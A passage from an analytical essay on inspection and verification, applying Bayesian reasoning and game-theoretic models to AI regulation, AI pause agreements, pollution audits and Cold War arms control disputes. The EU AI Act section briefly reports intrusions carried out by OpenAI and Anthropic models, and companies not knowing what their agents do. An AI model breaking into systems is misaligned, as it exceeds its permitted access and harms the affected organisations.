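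In the next table, the second test's overall false alarm rate stays at 2% and its hit rate at 90%. Only the share of the first test's false alarms that the second test repeats changes. That share can be at most 40%, which occurs when every compliant developer that fails the second test also failed the first.

| First-test false alarms that the second test repeats | Violation probability after two alarms | Violation probability after an alarm and a clean result |
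|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 94% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 75% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 3.9% |
| 40% | 42% | 5.2% |

If the threshold for a halt is 80%, two alarms justify a halt only when the two tests' errors are close to independent. An ordinary trial of the second test would not reveal correlated errors, because the test's false alarm rate among all compliant developers is 2% whether or not the errors are correlated. The regulator has to measure the second test's false alarm rate among developers who have already set off a false alarm on the first.

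A verifier can make two tests less likely to fail for the same reason by choosing a second test that relies on different evidence. Interviews with staff are a better check on a power meter than a second power meter, since a faulty cooling system would make both meters' readings misleading but wouldn't affect the staff's answers.

Delay also links the two tests, because a developer that learns of the first alarm may remove evidence before inspectors arrive. If this lowers the second test's hit rate from 90% to 50%, the probability of a violation is still 89% after a second alarm, but after a clean result it is 14% instead of 3%. Slow follow-up therefore mainly weakens the regulator's grounds for clearing a suspect after a clean result.

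### Response procedures in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act provides for escalating checks on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the European Commission's powers over these companies took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can request documents and other information, and if the answers are insufficient, it may evaluate the model. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

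The AI Office sent its first requests within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also concerned break-ins by their models that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, explains that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins.

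On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

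That last remark suggests that a company's report and its later answers can share the same error. If the company has not noticed an intrusion, both its original report and its answers to the Commission's questions will omit it. A second round of questions can therefore expose deliberate concealment, but it is a poor test for incidents the company never noticed. Outside evidence, such as logs from the affected organisations, would be a more independent check.

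The Commission has wide discretion over whether an answer is sufficient, whether to evaluate a model and whether to open an investigation. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations of both companies might begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Newsit notes that investigations could increase tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the Commission weighs this risk, it will have a higher cost ratio and need stronger evidence than the text of the law suggests.

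Suppose the Commission's evidence has a hit rate 50 percentage points above its false alarm rate, and every response is a fine of 3% of turnover. By the formula for the required response rate, the Commission would have to act on two thirds of alarms to deter a violation worth 1% of turnover. It could not deter a violation worth 2% even if it acted on every alarm. Bad publicity or restrictions on a model would add to the deterrent, but a fine below the maximum would weaken it.

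Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. A fixed date removes the choice of whether to audit, which is the kind of commitment Maschler's model describes, but it does not by itself commit anyone to imposing a penalty after a bad audit. A predictable date also helps a developer that can finish a violation between audits, unless the auditor examines records from the whole year.

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can follow up a suspicion within hours. According to Virkkunen, the AI Act already requires companies to have outside experts test very capable models. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) goes much further, proposing that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and computing logs, question employees, and examine the hardware, but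 would not operate the companies' systems.

This proposal includes a form of two-stage testing, in which AI agents would search the company's data for possible violations and inspectors would review what they flagged. Both stages rely heavily on the company's own records, so a missing or falsified log could mislead both the agents and the inspectors. Physical inspection and interviews offer a partly independent check.

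Choussat and Khoja say little about what should follow a confirmed violation. Inspectors might block the release of a model whose capabilities had increased too much, but the proposal sets no numerical limit. If one government refused or withdrew access, the other government could respond with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks. These threats might deter a refusal, but the proposal includes no rule for when to carry them out.

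IFP, an American think tank, comes closer to an advance commitment in its proposals for managing automated AI research. Its plan would specify in advance which activities pose severe risks and at what level. If a developer exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to applications of existing models. This would be easier to promise than a halt because it would do less harm if the alarm were false. But the thresholds do not exist yet, and the government would still have to decide how strong to make the incentives.

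A challenge inspection is a visit to a site that another treaty party considers suspicious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines such inspections with intelligence from member states and reports from whistleblowers. It also provides for embedded auditors in selected high-risk organisations.

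The draft defines the main violations precisely. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. It is much less definite about the response, which starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project, depending on the circumstances. The agreement is governed by an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so if the evidence pointed to a project in either country, that country's own government would sit on the council.

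Refusing a challenge inspection can itself be evidence of a violation. Suppose four in five violators would refuse, but so would one in ten compliant developers, to protect their trade secrets. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the probability of a violation from 25% to 73%. If inspectors could protect secrets well enough that only one in fifty compliant developers refused, a refusal would raise the probability from 25% to 93%.

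## Deterring a secret AI advance before it pays off

A regulator also has to decide how strongly a long period without an alarm suggests compliance. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains that monitoring under the START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, was meant both to confirm compliance and to deter violations. Confirming compliance provides *assurance*, a well-founded belief that the other side is keeping to the agreement. Monitoring can deter cheating without providing much assurance. Even a modest risk of detection may discourage a developer, but if a monitor misses most violations, finding none is weak evidence of compliance.

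The preprint *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes it possible to measure this gap. It models two rival countries that agree to pause developing more capable AI.

### The agreement game

One country leads and the other is six months behind. Each is both developer and regulator, because it could secretly break the pause and also watches for the other to do so. The game runs as follows:

1. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
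2. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring.
3. Each country pauses or secretly advances.
4. If only one advances, monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month.
5. If a finding arrives within a response window of w months, the other country restarts its own development or keeps waiting. If none arrives in time, the secret advance succeeds.

Findings are always true, so the false alarm rate is zero. The hit rate is the probability of a finding within the window. In Gan's main example, both countries have the same payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

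| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan derives these payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both advance. The probability of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

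The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to the country and waiting only 0.6. Restarting recovers a share of control worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. But development costs another 0.6, and the greater risk to the country's survival subtracts 0.2.

A country that secretly advances gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if the other country finds out in time (1.0 instead of 2.5). It is indifferent between advancing and pausing when the probability of being found out in time is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. This is the same calculation as in the costly-inspection game.

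If findings arrive at rate m, the probability of none in w months is e^(−mw). Deterrence requires this to be no higher than 68%, so

minimum monitoring = ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383/w

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding would be about 31 months, far longer than the window.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, where 27 is another assumed figure. A country accepts the agreement only if pausing is worth at least as much as racing after this cost, so 2.5 − 27m must be at least 1.0. The highest m either country will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. This is above the minimum of 0.032, so the agreement can work at the start of the pause.

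Deterrence may still fail. If each country expects the other to advance, each does better by advancing too, however good the monitoring is. Gan shows only that mutual restraint is a possible equilibrium.

### Deterrence without assurance

At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that tried a secret advance would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement still deters a country from trying because it would lose a lot if it failed.

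Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival started a secret programme on the first day of the pause. Gan does not calculate how a year without findings should change that estimate, but Bayes' rule can be used to do so. The chance of finding nothing in a year is 68% if the programme exists and 100% if it does not. The odds of a secret programme therefore fall from 0.25 to 0.17, and the probability from 20% to 15%.

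The next table repeats this calculation for two higher levels of monitoring. In the last row, an attempted breakout (a secret advance that succeeds) has at most a 10% chance of going undetected. The figures here apply Gan's general formula for such a limit to his example.

| Monitoring | Findings per month | Timely finding if the rival advances | Probability of a secret programme after a year without findings | Cost to each country |
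|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum that deters | 0.032 | 32% | 15% | 0.9 |
| Most either country will pay for | 0.056 | 49% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Enough to limit undetected breakouts to 10% | 0.19 | 90% | 2% | 5.2 |

The amount of monitoring in the last row is six times what deterrence requires and over three times what the countries would pay for. Both countries would accept that much only if monitoring cost less than 30% of what Gan assumes.

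A longer period without findings gives more assurance, but the assurance comes too late. At the minimum level of monitoring, two years without findings would lower the probability of a programme that began on the first day to 10%, but the programme would have needed only 12 months. A rival may also start later. If the 20% chance of a programme starting were spread evenly over the first year, a year without findings would lower the probability only to 17%, because monitoring would have had little time to find programmes that started late in the year.

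A government that completely trusted Gan's payoffs would conclude that its rival gains nothing by cheating, and would feel assured before collecting any evidence. A prior of 20% makes sense if the government is unsure how much the rival wants a breakout, or whether the rival knows how good the monitoring is. If a successful breakout were worth 3.6 to the rival instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 42% chance of a timely finding, and the minimum in the example would no longer be enough. The countries could add the extra monitoring, but only if they knew they needed it.

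A government's confidence can therefore be misplaced if it misjudges how its rival responds to incentives or overestimates the hit rate of its monitoring. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warns that a government that wrongly believes an agreement has removed a threat is unlikely to develop other ways to reduce it.

O'Neill preferred the American standard, timely detection of militarily significant cheating, which lies between deterrence and complete assurance. Woolf notes that the United States has called treaties that meet this standard "effectively verifiable". A 32% chance of detection would hardly meet it, even if it were enough to deter cheating.

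### Why the response window shrinks

The follower's window is the time it would need to catch up with a paused leader. At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its progress comes from *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and must rely more on its own slower research.

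Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles research speed, so the follower could do research twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. The leader's visible advantage stays the same, but a secret programme would close the gap sooner.

A simplified formula shows how this works. If diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and u is the initial ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research, then

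catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

A catch-up time of 12 months and a six-month lead imply that u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13%. If the follower's own research becomes twice as fast, u halves and the catch-up time falls to 8.2 months. If it becomes four times as fast, the catch-up time falls to 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which more capable AI also speeds up research, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months for the same two speedups.

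The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need to keep the chance of a timely finding at 32%:

| Months since the pause began | Response window in months | Minimum findings per month | Cost to each country | Value of pausing after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
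| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so pausing is still slightly better at month 18 but clearly worse at month 24. The two options are worth the same at month 18.9, when the window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. After that, enough monitoring could still deter a secret advance, but neither country would be willing to pay for it.

The number of findings per month needed for a given level of assurance rises at the same rate. Limiting undetected breakouts to 10% would take 0.19 findings per month at the start of the pause and 0.40 after two years.

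Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent an agreement. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. If computing power did not grow, the window would not shrink, which is a reason to limit its growth as well as its use. In Gan's example, also requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research makes pausing safer and more valuable, and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

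Gan's test case, Plan A, includes a five-year pause. None of the variations above lasts that long, although he modelled a pause of only three years. Better algorithms could shorten the window too, even if computing power stayed constant. In a discussion of Plan A by the AI Futures Project, one commenter asked how a stricter agreement could survive the discovery of an extremely efficient algorithm, since both governments could then secretly build superintelligent AI.

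### How much depends on the assumptions

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan chose the cost of monitoring for illustration and writes that no evidence guides his values for survival and strategic control. The model supports the direction of the effect better than the timing. If computing power grows and everything else stays the same, deterring the follower requires more monitoring over time.

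The length of the agreement also depends on how similar the two countries are. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, at the start of the pause it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterrence would need 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would be possible at first.

If two countries have equal capability, any secret advance would immediately put the violator ahead. If being ahead were enough to win, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating, so an agreement is possible only if a violator needs a larger lead to win. If that lead equaled the progress the leader would make in the first 12 months of development at full speed, the agreement could last until month 12.4.

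Gan's definition of a successful breakout is also open to doubt, because it assumes that a leader loses its strategic position when the follower overtakes it. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full three years, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. This is because the follower loses the benefit of diffusion once it is ahead, and its own research is much slower. A breakout therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to harm its rival. If only the first to finish benefits, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

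Whether the leader's threat to restart is credible depends on the assumed risk of catastrophe. The payoffs include a 40% risk if both countries race, but the risk is 80% in the scenario Gan uses to model AI progress. With the scenario's risks, a leader that discovered a secret advance at the start of the pause would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Under these risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

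If a single country developing AI at full speed faced a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to restart would be credible from the start. But avoiding a race would be worth less, so at the same monitoring cost the agreement would fail almost immediately.

### If a finding might be false

The government in Gan's game can trust every finding. In practice, alarms can be false, and Gan acknowledges that this could make an agreement harder. His payoffs show how sure a government would need to be before it restarted.

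Suppose a restart always leads to a race, even if the rival was complying. The government then gets 1.0 from restarting. Waiting gives it 0.6 if the rival is cheating and 2.5 if the rival is complying. It therefore loses 1.5 by restarting when the rival is complying, and 0.4 by waiting when the rival is cheating. The ratio of these losses, k, is 1.5/0.4, or 3.75, so the government should restart only if the probability of cheating is above 79%.

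At the minimum level of monitoring, the hit rate over a year is 32%. If the false alarm rate over the same period is 1%, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 32. The decision then depends on the prior:

| Prior probability of a secret programme | Probability after an alarm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Restart |
| 5% | 63% | Wait |
| 1% | 24% | Wait |

The problem from O'Neill's model also arises here. With these error rates, an alarm justifies a restart only if the prior probability of cheating is above about 11%, so without an advance commitment the agreement could not hold the rate of cheating close to zero.

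False alarms also make compliance less attractive. If a compliant country faced a 20% chance that a false alarm would trigger a restart, compliance would be worth 2.2 instead of 2.5. The hit rate needed to deter cheating would then rise from 32% to 45%, even if the other government responded to every alarm. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control deals in general are harder to sustain the more often compliance leads to punishment.

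A follow-up test would help rule out false alarms, but it uses up part of the response window. In Gan's example, if two months pass between a finding and the restart, the agreement can last only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. A government with a 12-month window can more easily spend two months investigating than one with a six-month window. As computing power grows, the window shrinks, which leaves less time to check an alarm.

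### Monitoring that reveals too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman argue that expense rarely prevents arms control, because inspections cost little compared with weapons and war. They think the larger obstacle is that monitoring can reveal secrets that help the other side fight.

In their model, one state may arm secretly and the other may monitor it. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets two requirements. Under what they call the transparency requirement, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state complies. Under the security requirement, it must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or building more weapons, than keep the deal.

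The transparency requirement corresponds to Gan's minimum for deterrence, while the security requirement sets a different upper limit from his. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violator would get no bigger head start than it would have without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Gan reaches a less optimistic result because, in his game, monitoring costs money and findings arrive only after a delay.

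Even if Coe and Vaynman are right that money is rarely the problem, a shrinking window still matters because deterrence then requires more monitoring, which usually exposes more secrets. In the example, assurance takes about six times as many findings per month as deterrence, so two governments might accept enough access to deter each other but refuse the access needed to reassure them.

Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq between 1990 and 2003 shows what can happen when assurance fails. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by the end of this period, but it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the security service that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore had reason to fear that inspectors would expose how he was protected, even if it had no weapons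 to hide.

American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. But a refusal would raise the probability of a violation only from 25% to 26% if three in four compliant governments had similar fears and refused, rather than the one in ten assumed earlier for challenge inspections.

The lack of evidence of weapons did not reassure the United States either. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear and biological work before, so American intelligence agencies reasonably expected to find little even if the programmes continued. But they concluded that the programmes still existed largely because they had presumed it from the start.

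Better-designed inspections can reduce the conflict between transparency and security. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either. The two sides later agreed to more limited access. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew some violations might go undetected, but they considered the monitoring good enough and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

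For AI, the conflict depends partly on what else is in the data centre. An inspector who checks a training run might also see military work, commercial secrets or weaknesses in the site's security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends building AI data centres separately from other data centres and away from sensitive military installations. Inspectors could then examine the AI work more closely while learning less about anything else.

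Another approach is to build the equivalent of the missile sensor into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that could verify claims about a model's training or safety tests while protecting private information. If they worked as intended, governments could get more assurance about a known data centre without giving up more secrets. But the chips would provide no evidence about data centres that don't use them, and the paper warns that fears about those sites could lead governments to continue an AI race in secret.

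## What inspections have done in practice

Models of inspection assume particular payoffs and people who calculate well. Outside AI, researchers have tested some of the models' predictions on students in laboratories and on polluting factories. The Cold War also left a record of disputed alarms.

### Heavier penalties in the laboratory

In the costly-inspection game, a heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections and leaves violations unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig. Half were potential thieves and half were inspectors for all 30 rounds. In each round, a computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each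 inspector could spend 5 points to find out whether one of the two had stolen, and earned 10 points for catching a thief.

The penalty for a thief was 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 points in the other 15. Inspectors break even when half of the potential thieves steal, so the theory predicts 50% theft under both penalties.

| | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
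| Theft, light penalty first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, heavy penalty first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, light penalty first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, heavy penalty first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

The observed ranges cover the middle half of the 15 rounds. The heavier penalty reduced inspections, but by much less than predicted. It reduced theft more than it reduced inspections.

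The heavy penalty reduced stealing because the inspectors didn't cut back enough to offset it. In the groups that began with the light penalty, about 40% of potential thieves stole once the penalty was heavy. Each inspection then lost the inspector 1 point on average (10 × 0.4 − 5), but inspectors still inspected more than a third of the time. At that rate, stealing lost the thief about 4 points on average. If the inspectors had cut back to inspecting 20% of the time, a thief would have broken even.

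Rauhut and Junker also simulated the game. Players who always chose the best response to the average of their past experience came close to the predicted rates over 1,000 rounds, although the rates swung widely. This supports Tsebelis's claim that people can reach the equilibrium by trial and error, at least on average. The simulated players who most resembled the human ones made decisions that were about half calculation and half chance. But chance pushes every rate toward 50%, so the simulation is a poor guide to rare violations. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of randomness they chose.

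Fifteen rounds may also be too few to show whether the drop in theft lasts. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009), which also reports on 196 participants, found that people learn only slowly in inspection games, so the drop could be temporary, as Tsebelis expected.

The theory also predicts that a larger reward for catching violators should reduce violations without increasing inspections. In an experiment with 200 participants, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) found that stronger incentives for inspectors did reduce theft but also led to more inspections. People responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own.

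*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for violators with bonuses for people who comply. Standard theory predicts that the fines in this game reduce violations and the bonuses increase them. Both predictions make sense if the inspecting side pays the bonuses and keeps the fines, as the bus company does. The fines did reduce violations in the experiment. If the inspecting side kept them, this result doesn't contradict the paradox of penalties.

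### When factories pay their own auditors

Inspections in the Leipzig experiment always revealed the truth, but real inspectors can make mistakes or have reasons not to report what they find.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, they changed the system in four ways:

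- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecked ones.

Under the ordinary system, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although measuring pollution properly cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently made up at least some of their readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while rechecks found that 59% did. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the rechecks found 19% in that range. Readings just under the limit made a plant look compliant without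 attracting attention.

The next table covers all the pollutants in the study. The first two rows follow from the compliance rates Duflo and colleagues report, and the last two give the best case for each system, in which auditors never report a violation that isn't there.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to rechecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
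| Highest possible hit rate | 35% | 86% |
| Lowest possible share of clean results that were wrong | 34% | 8% |

Auditors raised more than twice as many alarms after the reform, although violations had become slightly less common. A regulator that judged compliance by the number of alarms would have concluded that pollution was getting much worse.

The reform improved the reliability of the clean results much more. At least a third of them were wrong under ordinary audits, so the regulator had good reason to distrust them. It believed the audits were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them. O'Neill's model also suggests largely ignoring results that provide little evidence about guilt.

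Deterrence had only a small effect on how believable an alarm was. The prior odds of a violation fell from 0.80 to 0.63, a factor of 1.3, compared with 8.7 in O'Neill's main example. Part of this drop could be due to chance. The drop was clearer for air pollutants, where the odds fell by a factor of 1.9, while violations of the water limits hardly changed.

Alarms may have become less convincing for another reason. An auditor who depends on a plant for business has little reason to accuse it falsely, so the few alarms under the ordinary system were probably reliable. Suppose ordinary auditors wrongly flagged 1% of compliant readings, and reformed auditors, who took more real measurements, wrongly flagged 4%. Given the figures in the table, 96% of the old alarms and 93% of the new ones would be correct, but the old system would have missed about two thirds of violations.

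About six months after the last audits, plants with reformed audits also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It could order a plant's electricity cut off, and in the year before the experiment it disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants.

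After a verification upgrade, a regulator should lower its prior more for some violations than for others. In Gujarat, the chance of extreme pollution fell more than the chance of a reading slightly over the limit. Similarly, an AI developer that expects a fine for late paperwork and a shutdown for a hidden training run may give up the hidden run but still file late.

Some auditors worked at both kinds of plant at the same time, and they too reported higher pollution at the reformed plants. The same auditor's hit rate can therefore change with the incentives. The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the plants received all the parts together, but Duflo and colleagues report non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

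### Twice as many inspections

The regulator in Gujarat relies on auditors and also sends its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations, according to the study's working paper, but Duflo and colleagues found that it was no more likely to identify extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the average inspection in this group cost plants only about half as much as an ordinary one, because the regulator imposes large costs mainly on extreme polluters. With twice as many inspections at half the cost, a plant's expected cost stays about the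 same, so the models would predict little extra deterrence.

The regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the 2018 study's simulations, inspections at plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number at random plants, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

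Targeting also affects how much a regulator should trust a finding. Suppose an inspection flags 80% of violating plants and wrongly flags 5% of compliant ones. If 40% of the plants the regulator suspects are violating, a flag at one of them has a 91% chance of being correct. If 10% of all plants are violating, a flag at a randomly chosen plant has only a 64% chance of being correct. The inspection is equally accurate in both cases, but the regulator's grounds for suspicion are additional evidence of a violation.

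These results qualify the case for choosing whom to inspect by a publicly known lottery. A lottery makes sense when the regulator can't tell one target from another. When it has useful suspicions, it could commit to a total number of visits and use most of them where it expects to find violations. It should still choose a few at random, because it can't learn from targeted visits alone how common violations are among developers it doesn't suspect.

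### Accusations against the Soviet Union

In 1987, the Reagan administration published a list of 12 certain or likely Soviet violations of arms control agreements. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supported such agreements, replied to each point. O'Neill compared the two documents to find out what the disagreements were about:

| Subject of the dispute | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
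| Facts | 6 | Whether Soviet underground nuclear tests were larger than a treaty allowed |
| Treaty wording | 2 | Whether encrypting data from missile tests "impedes" verification |
| Both | 2 | Whether a missile was too heavy under the rules |
| Neither | 2 | A radar at Krasnoyarsk that both American sides considered a violation |

Better monitoring could have helped with at most eight of the 12. When a dispute is over wording, both sides may agree about what happened, so detecting more violations would not settle it. The European AI Office faces this problem too, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the break-ins that the office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about.

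Soviet accusations against the United States followed a similar pattern. Some concerned facts, such as whether the United States had supplied nuclear material to Israel. Others concerned treaty wording, such as whether new radars in Greenland and Britain counted as permitted modernisation. The United States acknowledged one deliberate breach, which was converting more B-52 bombers to carry cruise missiles than the SALT II treaty allowed.

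Doubts continued under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The declared Soviet inventory didn't match the CIA's production records, and Soviet missiles were apparently seen outside the area where the treaty permitted them. O'Neill expected more such cases as verification became more thorough and covered more weapons.

The disputes are also a poor test of how officials update their beliefs, because a public accusation may not reveal what the accuser believes. O'Neill considered many of the charges rhetorical and noted that opponents of arms control sometimes used accusations to weaken agreements. *The politics of verification*, published by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describes similar behaviour in negotiations. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. His chief negotiator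 thought Nixon must have known that the demand was unlikely to succeed.

SIPRI argues that changes in the wider political relationship affect attitudes to verification more than progress in verification affects the relationship. If so, officials' prior odds that the other side is cheating may change for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Suppose a monitoring upgrade deters some cheating and should halve those odds, but a diplomatic crisis in the same year triples them. The odds would then be 50% higher than before the upgrade, and officials would find alarms more convincing despite the deterrent effect.

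In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military facilities and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet Union refused, and its refusal was as hard to interpret as Iraq's later obstruction of inspectors. American leaders feared a surprise attack, as SIPRI reports, but the United States also lacked accurate target data for its own nuclear attack, and the plans and photographs could have supplied it. The Soviet Union therefore had good reason to refuse whether or not it was planning an attack.

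### An unlikely place for a nuclear test

In 1979, an American satellite recorded a flash that resembled a nuclear explosion, apparently over the Atlantic near southern Africa. Some commentators suspected South Africa, or perhaps Israel, of testing its first nuclear weapon. Others doubted it because the sea there was rough, but O'Neill noted that rough seas might equally have attracted a country planning a test.

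Under Bayes' rule, the two sides would have to agree on the ratio of the chance that a secret tester would choose such a place to the chance that a false signal would appear to come from there. The location multiplies the odds of a test by this ratio. Suppose a fifth of the satellite's false signals seem to come from rough seas. If only 5% of secret testers would test there, the location cuts the odds of a test to a quarter of what they were. If half would test there because nobody would believe the evidence, the location multiplies the odds by 2.5.

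The direction of the effect therefore depends on how much a tester expects others to discount the evidence. O'Neill concludes that a difficult site makes cheating less likely, but this comes from a model in which the developer has only one way to cheat. A real tester would choose between several sites, and might pick the difficult one if the others were easier to watch.

A single case like this can't confirm or refute the model. To learn whether difficult sites attract or repel violators, a researcher would need many violations with known locations. For AI, chip smuggling may be easier to study this way than hidden training runs, because investigators have already documented a number of smuggling routes.

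### When finding nothing doesn't reassure

Iraq before 2003 posed the opposite problem, which was how to interpret inspectors' lack of findings. American intelligence agencies discounted the lack of findings because they expected Iraq to hide its weapons work well.

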